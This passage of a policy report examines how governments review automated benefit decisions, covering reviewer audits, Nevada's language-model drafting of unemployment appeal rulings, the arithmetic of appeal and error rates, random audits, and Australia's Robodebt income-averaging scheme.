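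Reviewers need the source records because they have no other way to tell that the output is wrong. Payroll records could have revealed errors in HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout, and weekly payslips could have done so in Michigan. Gosciak and colleagues recommend showing the exact policy text beside a suggestion, and are testing whether this makes caseworkers more accurate.

Managers should not score reviewers on speed or on agreement with the software, because either target rewards approving whatever appears on the screen. No experiment described here compared reviewers with and without such targets, but in Poland the way job centres organised the work was one of the things that affected how clerks used their power to overrule. Rewarding disagreement would be just as bad, since it would raise *w*. Managers can instead score reviewers on test cases with known answers.

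Reviewers should also write reasons whether they uphold or reverse a result. If only reversals need an explanation, a tired reviewer has an incentive to uphold the result. In the child-protection trial, teams with and without the score wrote notes on every family, whichever way they decided, so the trial does not show how much the notes contributed.

### How an auditor can spot a nominal review

| Sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
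|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | Time from opening a file to approving it, against the time needed just to read the records | Some cases are obvious |
| Almost no reversals | Reversal rate against a separate estimate of the software's error rate | The software is rarely wrong |
| Copied reasons | Identical wording across files, and whether reasons mention facts absent from the summary screen | Identical facts deserve identical reasons |
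| Missed test cases | Share of planted errors that reviewers correct | The planted cases look artificial |

Dividing the reversal rate by the software's error rate gives the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers change 1 per cent, they miss at least nine errors in ten. A 1 per cent reversal rate would be reasonable if the software were wrong in 1 per cent of cases. Green notes that regulators may treat a decision as automated if the reviewer always agrees with the software, so the reversal rate can also affect people's legal rights.

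Looking for copied reasons is becoming a less reliable way to detect unread files, because a language model can write a different, fluent paragraph for each one. Auditors then have to check the system's log to see whether the reviewer opened a payslip before signing a paragraph about it.

Planted cases give the most direct evidence, and the chatbot experiment is a good model for them. Gosciak and colleagues had specialists check the right answer to every question, then showed some caseworkers a wrong suggestion. An agency can alter the software's output in old files and mix those files into the normal queue, but it must stop the altered outputs before they affect anyone. It should also plant correct outputs that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

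An auditor learns little from planting only a few errors among the cases a reviewer checks. A reviewer who catches one error in five would miss all ten planted errors about 11 per cent of the time. If a team misses all 30 planted errors, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the team catches fewer than one in ten.

### Language models that draft appeal rulings

Nevada's employment department, DETR, turned to Google for help with a backlog of more than 40,000 unemployment appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the process. A referee, the official who decides the appeal, hears the parties over Zoom. A language model compares the transcript with earlier cases and the law, and recommends a decision. The referee then checks the findings and the legal references.

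The contract required the model to make decisions that state staff judged correct nine times out of ten, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not use all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said that staff had fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought". In March 2026 the department was still preparing to use it on live appeals. A later opinion article, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as in use and criticizes it because claimants cannot opt out and may not know about it.

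Some earlier claims about the tool are hard to reconcile with this. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, reported that decision times had fallen by up to 75 per cent, months before the tool handled live appeals. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) quoted an accuracy of 99.99 per cent for the department's AI on claims, though that figure may refer to a different tool or a narrower task.

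A single accuracy figure can also hide the most harmful errors. If 90 per cent of the decisions under appeal were right, a program that upheld all of them would be 90 per cent accurate but would never help a wronged claimant. An agency should publish separate accuracy rates for decisions that the referee should uphold and those the referee should reverse.

Outside tests give only a rough guide to such tools. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help people with food stamps, the best model scored about 77 per cent in October. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) cites research in which models gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time, but those tests are more than two years old. Neither source tested rulings written from a hearing transcript.

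The referee signs the ruling and is responsible for it. According to Fordham IPLJ, a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. After the referee, therefore, only the state's board of review can weigh the facts again. If referees approve drafts hastily, a court may be unable to correct the result.

The tool saves less time than advertised. The department says the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes and that checking it takes another 10 to 30, while a ruling without AI takes 10 minutes to several hours. Simple appeals could therefore take longer than before. Most of the time saved is on complex appeals, where a quick check is most likely to miss a mistake.

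Nevada's process has one real safeguard. The referee hears the witnesses before the draft exists, and so is much better placed to catch its errors than a clerk reading a mismatch on a screen. The department could strengthen this safeguard at almost no cost by making the referee enter a provisional outcome and the main reason for it before opening the draft. The log would then show how often referees changed their minds after reading the draft, and in which direction.

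The risk is greater if the same kind of model also made the first decision. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against wrongful refusals. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, and errs independently of the first decision, would propose refusing 100 of them again. If it shares the first model's misreading in half the cases, it would propose refusing 550: those 500 and another 50 of the rest. Tests on old appeals against decisions made by people would not reveal these shared errors. An agency could test the appeal tool on errors that the first model is known to have made, and hide the first decision and its reasons from the tool until it has produced a draft. New evidence from the claimant helps more than using a different supplier, because models trained on similar text can misread a rule in the same way.

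### When a human check adds little

Without software, a tired official with too many files often decides the case. Magesh and colleagues cite error rates of 20 to 40 per cent in a federal workers' compensation programme. They also cite estimates that 44 per cent of food-stamp denials are incorrect, though this may include procedural faults as well as wrong outcomes. As of 2017, injured veterans waited five to seven years on average for a decision on disability appeals, and an estimated 7 per cent died before getting one. In 54 per cent of comparisons in the Colorado trial, quality reviewers preferred questions written by the model alone to those the agency had sent, and in 31 per cent they preferred the agency's. There were only 90 comparisons, so the gap could be chance.

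If well-tested software errs in 2 per cent of cases and officials err in 20 per cent, requiring officials to approve each result can add delay and reduce accuracy. Checking 40,000 results at 20 minutes each would occupy about seven people for a year, and they might do more good hearing claimants who dispute their results. This argument is strongest where reliable records settle the question, such as whether somebody has reached pension age. It is much weaker where the result depends on an explanation, such as why somebody left a job, because the software may never have received the relevant facts.

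An agency can test whether its reviewers catch the software's mistakes by having experts decide a few hundred past cases from the full records, then comparing their answers with those of the software alone, the reviewers alone, and the reviewers with the software. The reviewers should work at their normal pace, with their normal backlog, because officials who know they are in a trial may take more care than usual. The experts will disagree on some cases, and the agency should count those separately instead of treating one expert's answer as correct.

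## Planning capacity, and finding the errors nobody appeals

Reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them. Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 adverse decisions in a year and 5 per cent of them, or 50,000, are wrongful. If 10 per cent of the people wrongly treated appeal, and 1 per cent of the other 950,000 do, there will be 5,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. Even if reviewers decide all of them correctly, only 34 per cent of the 14,500 appeals will succeed, and 45,000 wrongful decisions will stand because nobody appealed them.

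Treating the 34 per cent as the system's error rate would overstate that rate by a factor of about seven, and counting only the 5,000 reversals in a million decisions would understate it by a factor of ten.

### Reversal rates and error rates

The success rate depends on the error rate and on who appeals. With *s* for the success rate, *e* for the error rate and *k* for how many times likelier a wrongly treated person is to appeal than a rightly treated one,

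s ÷ (1 − s) = k × e ÷ (1 − e)

An agency can read *s* off its own records, but it doesn't know *k*. The same 34 per cent is compatible with very different systems:

| Wrongly treated people are likelier to appeal by a factor of | Error rate behind a 34 per cent success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 30 | 1.7% |

Medicare Advantage is the part of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people that private insurers run. Patients need the insurer's approval in advance for many treatments. Staff make some of these decisions and software helps with others, but appeals work the same way for both. KFF, a US health research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5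 per cent of the refusals and at least partly won 80.7 per cent of those appeals.

The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, had earlier drawn a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts checked the case files, and doctors read the medical records where necessary. In 2022 HHS OIG reported their conclusion that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If 13 per cent of refusals were wrong and 80 per cent of appeals succeeded, wrongly refused patients were about 27 times as likely to appeal as correctly refused patients.

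Even so, many wrongful refusals stood. In 2019 patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, reversing about 6 per cent of all refusals. If every reversal corrected one of the 13 per cent of refusals that were wrongful, about half of the wrongful refusals remained.

The insurers' trade body called the sample "extraordinarily small", Pandya reports, because it covered 247 requests and raised concerns about only 33. The sample's margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way. It is too small to rank 15 insurers, and the uncorrected share could be anything from a third to two-thirds, but it easily rules out an error rate of 80 per cent. KFF makes a better objection, that an appeal may succeed because it adds a document missing from the first request. The refusal was still wrongful, because the patient was entitled to the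 treatment, but the insurer should prevent such refusals by asking for the document earlier.

Appeal rates depend heavily on which decisions are counted, as a British disability benefit shows. Officials at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decide claims for Personal Independence Payment after an assessment. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million initial decisions from 2021 to 2025. Claimants appealed 7 per cent of them and won 65 per cent of the appeals that tribunals heard, so tribunals overturned 3 per cent of all initial decisions. But 54 per cent of initial decisions awarded the benefit. Of the 1.7 million refusals, up to 15 per cent led to an appeal and up to 6.5 per cent were overturned at a hearing. The true shares are lower, because some appellants already had an award and wanted a larger one.

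When DWP reviewed existing awards, claimants won 80 per cent of the appeals heard, yet tribunals overturned only 1 per cent of all review decisions. DWP conceded 45 per cent of appeals against review decisions before the hearing, compared with 19 per cent of appeals against initial decisions. An agency that concedes its weakest cases early will lose a smaller share of hearings without having made fewer mistakes.

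A low success rate is no more reassuring, as the 99 per cent refusal rate in South Africa's grant appeals showed. Published percentages can also hide whether anybody appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that insurers reporting that 0 per cent of appeals succeeded don't have to say whether they received any.

### Who does not appeal

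Some people don't know that they can appeal, or can't work out how. The ERISA Advisory Council's *2024 ERISA claims and appeals procedures* (2025), a report on American employers' health plans, cites a survey that attributed the low number of appeals to these two causes. Others drop out because there is another stage to get through. People with insurance from the Affordable Care Act marketplaces can take a rejected internal appeal to an outside reviewer, but only 4 per cent did in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

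DWP has had such an extra stage since 2013. Claimants must ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", an internal review, before they can go to a tribunal. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, traced the effect in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*. In 2019-20 a little over 40 per cent of refused applicants asked for reconsideration, DWP refused 66 per cent of those, and 52 per cent of the people refused again went on to appeal. By 2025-26 the three figures were a little over 30 per cent, 74 per cent and 44 per cent. The number of refused applicants who reached a tribunal therefore fell from about 137 to about 98 in every 1,000.

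The share of tribunal appeals that succeeded fell too, from 76 to 65 per cent. DWP's decisions may have improved, or people with good cases may have given up, and the appeal figures can't separate these explanations. Between 30 and 40 per cent of applicants who asked for a reconsideration were refused and went no further.

Illness itself makes it harder to appeal. For 39 per cent of people receiving Personal Independence Payment, the main recorded condition is psychiatric. Someone with severe anxiety has to challenge the same department twice and then speak at a hearing. The reconsideration typically takes six weeks, and the tribunal takes an average of 35 weeks. Someone with rent arrears may have to take whatever work or loan is available long before the hearing.

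People can also have good reason to fear appealing. A British tribunal can lower an award as well as raise it, so a claimant who receives half of what they are due risks losing that half. Migrants may not want to draw official attention to themselves, and they find it harder to judge the danger when a letter is in a language they read badly. In South Africa, an appeal requires an internet connection. People may also sensibly give up when the sum is small.

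Scotland has removed one of these risks. If Social Security Scotland cuts or stops a disability payment, the claimant can apply for Short-term Assistance, which keeps the payment at its old level during the challenge and need not be repaid. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) set out to examine whether people apply.

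In American unemployment insurance, people who win an appeal can still lose benefits. O'Rourke (2025) explains in *Workers Denied* that a state pays successful appellants only for the weeks they claimed. Someone found ineligible may see no point in filing a claim every week, and then receive nothing for the missed weeks after winning. A sentence in the refusal letter telling people to keep claiming while they appeal could prevent this.

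An agency can look for obstacles to appealing by comparing appeal rates between groups, but only if it knows the error rate in each group. If Polish speakers appeal half as often as everyone else, the agency may be making fewer errors in their cases or may be failing to reach them.

### Turning appeals into staff

The 14,500 appeals in the example arrive at about 290 a week over a 50-week year. If each takes 90 minutes, and a reviewer has 28 hours a week for casework after training and meetings, the agency needs

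290 × 1.5 ÷ 28 = 15.5 reviewers

Sixteen reviewers can close 299 cases a week, which looks sufficient. Then a stale payroll file produces 1,000 extra appeals. The team has fewer than nine cases a week to spare, so it needs 115 weeks to clear them. Nineteen reviewers could close 355 cases a week and would be done in under 16 weeks. The time to recover is

weeks to clear = extra cases ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

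and as arrivals approach capacity the divisor shrinks towards zero. A manager who cuts the last three reviewers because they seem underused saves about a sixth of the payroll and makes recovery seven times slower.

The number of open cases equals weekly arrivals multiplied by the average wait in weeks, so the agency can turn a target time into a limit on open cases. At 290 arrivals a week, a four-week target allows 1,160 open cases. This count gives an earlier warning of delays than the average age of closed cases, which leaves out everyone still waiting.

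Small shortfalls in tribunal capacity add up if nobody corrects them. At the end of 2025-26, British tribunals that hear disputes with the state had almost 330,000 open cases, a record. The IFS estimates that about 13 per cent more capacity in the social security tribunal, or some 2,500 extra sitting days a year, would have kept its backlog from growing over the four years from 2021-22. The immigration and asylum tribunal would have needed 35 per cent more. The IFS adds that such increases may not have been possible with the money available.

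Part of the asylum appeals backlog arose because the Home Office worked through its queue of undecided claims faster, and refused applicants appealed. The IFS estimates that this accounted for roughly a third of the upward pressure on asylum appeals between 2016 and 2025. Senior President of Tribunals (2026), the judge who leads the tribunals, also links the heavier workload to a surge in Home Office decisions. An agency that automates its first decisions can increase its reviewers' workload in the same way overnight. In the example, every 1,000 adverse decisions create about 22 hours of review, and the software budget should include the cost of that time.

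The estimate should allow for clearer notices prompting more appeals. If they led 30 per cent of wrongly treated people to appeal instead of 10 per cent, the agency would receive 24,500 appeals, need about 26 reviewers to keep up, and correct 15,000 wrongful decisions instead of 5,000. Planners of emergency orders should assume that far more than 1 or 2 per cent of recipients will object, as happened in Israel.

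Wrong first decisions also cost the agency money. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right the first time* (2024) estimated that DWP spent £23-29 million administering the 59,400 cases from 2019/20 that claimants won at appeal, or roughly £390 to £490 each. That money could instead pay for a phone call before the first refusal.

### When the queue grows anyway

Hiring more staff reduces backlogs if the agency can find people. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, DWP has cleared more reconsiderations than it received since October 2025, which coincided with an increase in decision-making staff. The median wait fell from 87 days that October to 43 in April 2026. Reviewers did not obviously become more careless, since 26 per cent of the reconsiderations cleared in the latest quarter changed the award, close to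 the five-year average of 28 per cent.

An agency can slow new decisions within a day, whereas hiring reviewers takes months. If the agency with 16 reviewers halves its adverse decisions, arrivals drop to 145 a week once earlier cases have worked through, and the team clears the extra 1,000 appeals in about six and a half weeks instead of 115. HMRC's weekly cap on Child Benefit enquiries had the same effect. An agency can set a rule in advance, such as releasing no new batch of decisions while more than 1,160 appeals are open. The drawback is that some ineligible people keep their payments for longer.

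An agency can also reverse a decision automatically when it misses its deadline, as with an overdue quarantine objection. How well that works for benefits depends on the success rate of appeals. In the worked example, two-thirds of the automatic reversals would go to people who were rightly refused. Among the disability appeals that tribunals heard, about two-thirds would go to people with a good case. A provisional reversal is safer because the payment resumes but a reviewer still decides the appeal. People may file more weak appeals if they expect the agency to be late, and reviewers may reject cases hastily to meet the deadline.

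If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In 2025 these insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in marketplace plans, where no such automatic step exists. KFF reports that HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more closely. But the three markets also differ in their patients and rules.

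Identical cases can share one decision. Software attaches a reason and a data source to every refusal, so the agency can sort open appeals by both. If reviewers pick 30 cases at random from a group and find the same fault in all 30, probably at least nine in ten of the group have it, and the agency can provisionally reverse every refusal in the group. But rejecting a whole group of appeals because the sampled refusals were correct would deny a hearing to the few people whose facts were different.

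### Appeals written with AI

Judges and tribunal heads say chatbots are increasing their caseloads. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) collects the main claims. Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, expected many more claims because AI can produce them for free. Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which decides workplace disputes, said its cases had risen from a little over 30,000 a year to about 44,000 in 2024-25. He considered AI the only reasonable explanation for most of the rise, and expected 50,000 to 55,000 cases the following year. The commission then received 44,039 cases in ten months, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. The article adds that New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints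 body describe a similar pattern.

Tomlinson and Meers are more cautious. They think nobody has yet established how far AI is responsible, or whether it works by telling people about their rights or by doing the writing for them. These are also mostly disputes with employers, landlords and banks. Disability benefit appeals in Britain fell from about 95,000 in 2019-20 to about 87,000 in 2025-26, a period when chatbots became common. Requests for reconsideration in the quarter to April 2026 were 10 per cent higher than a year earlier, but new claims were up 15 per cent. Perhaps the sickest claimants use chatbots least, or perhaps writing was never their main obstacle.

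The evidence on the quality of AI-drafted submissions comes mostly from lawyers, many of whom act for the employers defending the claims. HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk* reports their complaint that many submissions are inaccurate, irrelevant or speculative. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* describes increasingly long filings that quote statutes and cases at length. Neither gives figures.

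Longer appeal letters can make everyone wait longer. If they raise the time per case from 90 to 100 minutes, 16 reviewers close 269 cases a week instead of 299. With 290 arriving, the backlog grows by 21 a week, and someone who sent three handwritten lines waits longer because others sent ten pages. Rich (2026), a barrister, quotes an English court's warning that badly behaved litigants reduce other people's access to the court. Its public law cases had risen by 35 per cent in a year and by a similar amount the year before.

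AI could also reach some of the 45,000 people in the example who never appeal. If it doubled everyone's appeal rate, the agency would get 29,000 appeals and correct 10,000 wrongful decisions, and the success rate would stay at 34 per cent. If it doubled the rate only among people whose decisions were correct, the agency would get 24,000 appeals and correct no extra decisions, and the success rate would be 21 per cent. An agency should therefore track both the number and the rate of successful appeals before it concludes that AI is only adding unfounded appeals.

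Hatcher's commission has changed its forms so that people must disclose their use of AI. That helps to count such cases, but a reviewer who trusts disclosed drafts less would penalise people for being honest. A short form, where people explain in a few hundred words which recorded fact is wrong and what shows it, does more for fairness. Fluent writing then gives less of an advantage, and the reviewer spends the time on evidence such as payslips.

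### Random audits

To find the errors nobody appeals, somebody has to investigate decisions that nobody has complained about. An auditor draws cases at random from all adverse decisions and works out afresh what each result should have been. The number of cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *m* the margin and 1.96 the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. For a rate near 5 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is 1,825. It hardly matters whether the agency made a hundred thousand decisions or ten million. At three hours a case, the audit would occupy about four people for a year. Accepting a margin of two points cuts the sample to 456, which makes it affordable to measure several groups separately.

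The United States has audited refusals of unemployment insurance for many years. Federal regulation requires nearly all state agencies to take part, according to the US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management*, and the results are public. Each year auditors examine at least 150 refusals per state for each of three reasons: too little past earnings, the way the last job ended, and later conduct such as not looking for work. They interview people and collect new evidence rather than relying on the old file.

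In 2023 the auditors found that 11.3, 11.1 and 12.9 per cent of the three types of refusal were wrongful. O'Rourke's figures for the first and third types imply nearly 590,000 wrongful refusals. By the time the audit finished, states had corrected only 13 per cent of the wrongful refusals about earnings and 2 per cent of those about how a job ended, although some appeals may have succeeded later. In 45 per cent of the wrongful refusals about earnings, the state agencies could not have detected the error by following their normal procedures, which is a good argument for interviewing people.

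Audit samples are small for a single state. In an example report by the US Department of Labor, 128 audited cases give a wrongful refusal rate of 11.55 per cent, plus or minus 5.95 points. A state could use a sample that size to detect a rate as high as Georgia's, where 35 per cent of earnings refusals were wrong, but not to tell whether a reform had cut its rate from 12 to 10 per cent. Georgia's audit also found that wrong wage records caused 98 per cent of the errors.

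People who don't answer the auditor are a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose 365 of 1,825 people never reply, and 73 of the other 1,460 were wrongly refused, or 5 per cent. The error rate for the whole sample would be 4 per cent if every decision about the 365 was correct, and 24 per cent if every one was wrong. Visiting the 365 at home would narrow that range far more than doubling the sample.

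Spreading the audit over the year allows it to give early warning of a rise in errors. If auditors check 35 cases a week and the system has a 5 per cent error rate, they will find six or more wrongful decisions in a week less than once in a hundred weeks. If mistakes were as common as in HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout, they would find about 20 in the first week.

### Who can demand an audit, and who can stop a system

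| Body | Can it get a random audit? | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Department that funds or supervises the agency | Yes, if the law lets it require one | Often, through its control of money or approval |
| Audit office or inspector general | Yes, it can usually draw the sample itself | No, it recommends |
| Ombudsman | It can examine files and recommend an audit | No |
| Data protection authority in the EU | It can demand the records | Yes, it can ban the processing |
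| Public register of algorithms | No | No |

A register helps outsiders learn that a system exists, and a useful entry would also include the latest audited error rate and appeal figures. Data protection authorities have the strongest formal power, but they examine whether the agency handles personal data lawfully, which is only part of deciding whether a claimant was entitled to the money.

Inspectors general can identify a problem precisely and still have to wait for an agency to act. In June 2026, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reported that patients had appealed 18 per cent of refusals of nursing-facility care and won 95 per cent of those appeals. The report raised concerns about the refusals that nobody had appealed. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, did not explicitly agree or disagree with its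 three recommendations.

Even compulsory, published audits do not lower the error rate by themselves. In most years since 2011, the national rates for wrongful unemployment refusals have stayed between 10 and 15 per cent. Because of the audits, states pay many of the wrongly refused people in the sample, but in Georgia state rules blocked payment in more than a quarter of the wrongful cases. Wrongly refused people outside the sample, who are far more numerous, gain nothing from the audit unless the state also changes its procedure.

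To stop a system, a body needs the legal power to suspend adverse decisions before anybody has won a case. It also needs direct access to files, logs and the people affected, so that the agency can't delay the audit by withholding them. The error threshold should be fixed before launch, because an agency under pressure may otherwise explain away a bad result as unusual. If the limit is 5 per cent, a system exactly at the limit would produce about 91 wrongful decisions in an audit of 1,825 cases, and chance alone would rarely push the count to 110. The rule could be that at 110 the body suspends adverse decisions until the agency persuades it to allow them again.

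The suspension should cover only decisions that take something away, as the pause in Medicaid terminations did, so that people still get the payments the program approves. CMS could insist on that pause because it helps to pay for Medicaid. An ombudsman has no such leverage over an agency, so a legislature that wants an ombudsman to be able to stop a system has to grant that power by statute and provide the staff to run the audits. Before the agency restarts the system, the auditing body should draw a fresh random sample, because the agency will have started its fixes with the cases that revealed the fault.

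## When tribunal wins do not change the rule: Australia's Robodebt

An appeal that exposes a faulty rule helps other people only if the agency then changes the rule. From 2016, an Australian tribunal repeatedly rejected the calculation that Robodebt used to raise welfare debts. The government did not challenge those rulings but kept using the calculation until November 2019.

### How averaging created debts

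Working-age Australians' benefits depend on what they earn each fortnight. Employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, sometimes a whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided that pay evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

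Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings, and declares all of this correctly. Suppose also that people on benefit can earn $150 a fortnight without losing anything, and that every further dollar costs them 50 cents. The software then calculates as follows:

1. The year's pay is 13 × $1,500 = $19,500.
2. Divided by 26, that is $750 in every fortnight.
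3. In each fortnight on benefit, $750 is $600 over the limit, so she should have received $300 less.
4. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, she owes $300 × 13 = $3,900.

The scheme also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which brings the bill to $4,290. She received the right amount and owes nothing.

Averaging does not always create a false debt. If someone on benefit all year earns $500 in one fortnight and $700 in the next, averaging gives the correct total reduction of $450. If they earn nothing in one fortnight and $300 in the next, averaging misses a $75 reduction that should have applied. The big false debts fell on people like the casual worker, who had worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest.

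The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had evidence of this before the scheme began. In 2014 it found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. Some of the differences may have been small. Staff had seldom used averaging before, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that their pay was steady.

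Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set the policy, advised in 2014 that averaged debts might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 avoided the problem by omitting any mention of averaging and stating that income assessment would not change.

### Disproving a debt from old payslips

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years alone and left most of this work to the people under review. The earlier reviews had probably found most of the overpaid money, so the remaining mismatches were weaker grounds for suspicion.

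A letter told people to go online and confirm or correct their employer's figure. The designers left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to reply online. Disproving a debt could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

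The software averaged people's income over the year if they did not reply, and also if they confirmed the employer's total. That total was often correct, but people who confirmed it received no warning that the software would average it and bill them. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, partly because the department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. The department could therefore have expected to raise most debts by averaging.

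The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). At one stage it produced 20,000 a week, as many as staff had previously reviewed in a year. It cannot have kept up that pace for long, since it would have reached its total in about 40 weeks.

### Rulings that nobody else could read

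People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal after an internal review. At its first tier, hearings were private, the department normally did not attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could ask for a second hearing at a higher tier, whose decisions were usually public.

Carney, a law professor, was then a member of the tribunal. In a case he decided in March 2017, he asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply skipped two of the questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that tax office totals could not prove an overpayment, so no debt existed in law. He made four more such rulings that year.

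Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it, according to Justice Emilios Kyrou, who became the first president of the tribunal's successor (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). The department cited the disagreement among members as a reason to continue. But the commission found that the decisions in the department's favour had not considered the laws that might make averaging unlawful, The Canberra Times reports. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for the payments agency, told Parliament that in over 500 tribunal cases the government's lawyers had never argued that any law allowed averaging (Shorten, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

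The department did not appeal any of the adverse first-tier rulings. Its lawyers usually concluded that the tribunal had made no legal error, which was as good a reason to stop averaging as it was not to appeal. In May 2018 one adviser gave another reason, which was that an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The department did not mention Carney's decision to the tribunal in later cases. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted that she had never read the decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), and nobody told the department's head about the adverse rulings. So a person who won had their debt set aside, but the next person with the same kind of debt had to start again without knowing that anyone had won.

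The government did not renew Carney's tribunal appointment when it ended in September 2017. The commission found too little evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney could now criticise the scheme in public, and an article he published in 2018 helped prompt the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm for advice. In August 2018, the firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

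Averaging ended only when debtors went to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In the first case, Madeleine Masterton's, the department reduced the debt to zero before the court could rule. In the second, *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government conceded, and on 27 November 2019 the court declared that the averaged debt had no valid basis. Earlier that month, the government had announced it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. A class action settlement and refunds followed.

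The court ruled 32 months after Carney's first decision. If the department had raised debts at an even pace from the first pilot in April 2015, about 460,000 of them, or 58 per cent, would have come after Carney's decision. The pilots were small, so the true number may be higher.

### Appeal the ruling or apply it to everyone

Robodebt suggests that when a tribunal rejects the method an agency uses to make mass decisions, the agency should have a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone the method affected. When the Federal Court approved the class action settlement in 2021, it concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed against them, as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*.

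An agency can also ask the legislature to change the law. For Robodebt, this would have meant changing the conditions on which people had received their money years earlier, and the commission thought the change would certainly have met opposition in Parliament. That is a reason for requiring agencies to do this, because ministers would have had to defend averaging openly.

An agency has to know which rulings concern its method. Suppose one appellant wins because she finds a payslip, and another because the tribunal holds that averaging cannot prove a debt. Both count as reversals, but only the second bears on other people's debts. The agency therefore needs to record why it lost each case and label every decision with the rule that produced it. The department had not labelled Robodebt cases, so finding them for the commission meant searching the tribunal's debt files by hand for suspiciously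 even earnings.

Several arrangements could force an agency to respond:

| Arrangement | What it could have done in Robodebt | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing rulings | Let other debtors and their lawyers cite Carney's decision | Most debtors never look for rulings |
| Test case | Settled the legal question once, at a senior level | The agency can cancel the debt before the ruling |
| Class action | Covered people who had never appealed | It usually comes years after the harm |
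| Duty to report | Told ministers and the head of the department | They can read the report and do nothing |
| Trigger after repeated losses | Stopped new debts without anyone deciding to intervene | It needs accurate labels and an agreed threshold |

A trigger should be hard to set off by accident. If tribunal members wrongly reject a valid rule one time in ten, and decide independently, the chance that they reject it in at least three of the first five cases is below 1 per cent. Members questioned averaging in about four cases in five, and at that rate the chance of their doing so in at least three of the first five would have been about 93 per cent. Publishing rulings makes members' decisions less independent, because they may follow one another's mistakes.

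Under such a scheme, the first adverse ruling would start the 60 days and pause the collection of disputed debts. Three losses in five would also stop the agency from raising new debts. If the agency cancelled a debt after an appeal began, as it did with Masterton's, that would count as a loss unless the person had supplied new evidence. This would prevent the agency from avoiding the trigger by settling.

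### When the tribunal is wrong

Tribunals hear thousands of cases quickly, and members sometimes contradict one another. An agency that changed its rules after every loss would treat people inconsistently and might replace a correct rule with a wrong one. A later Australian dispute shows this risk is real.

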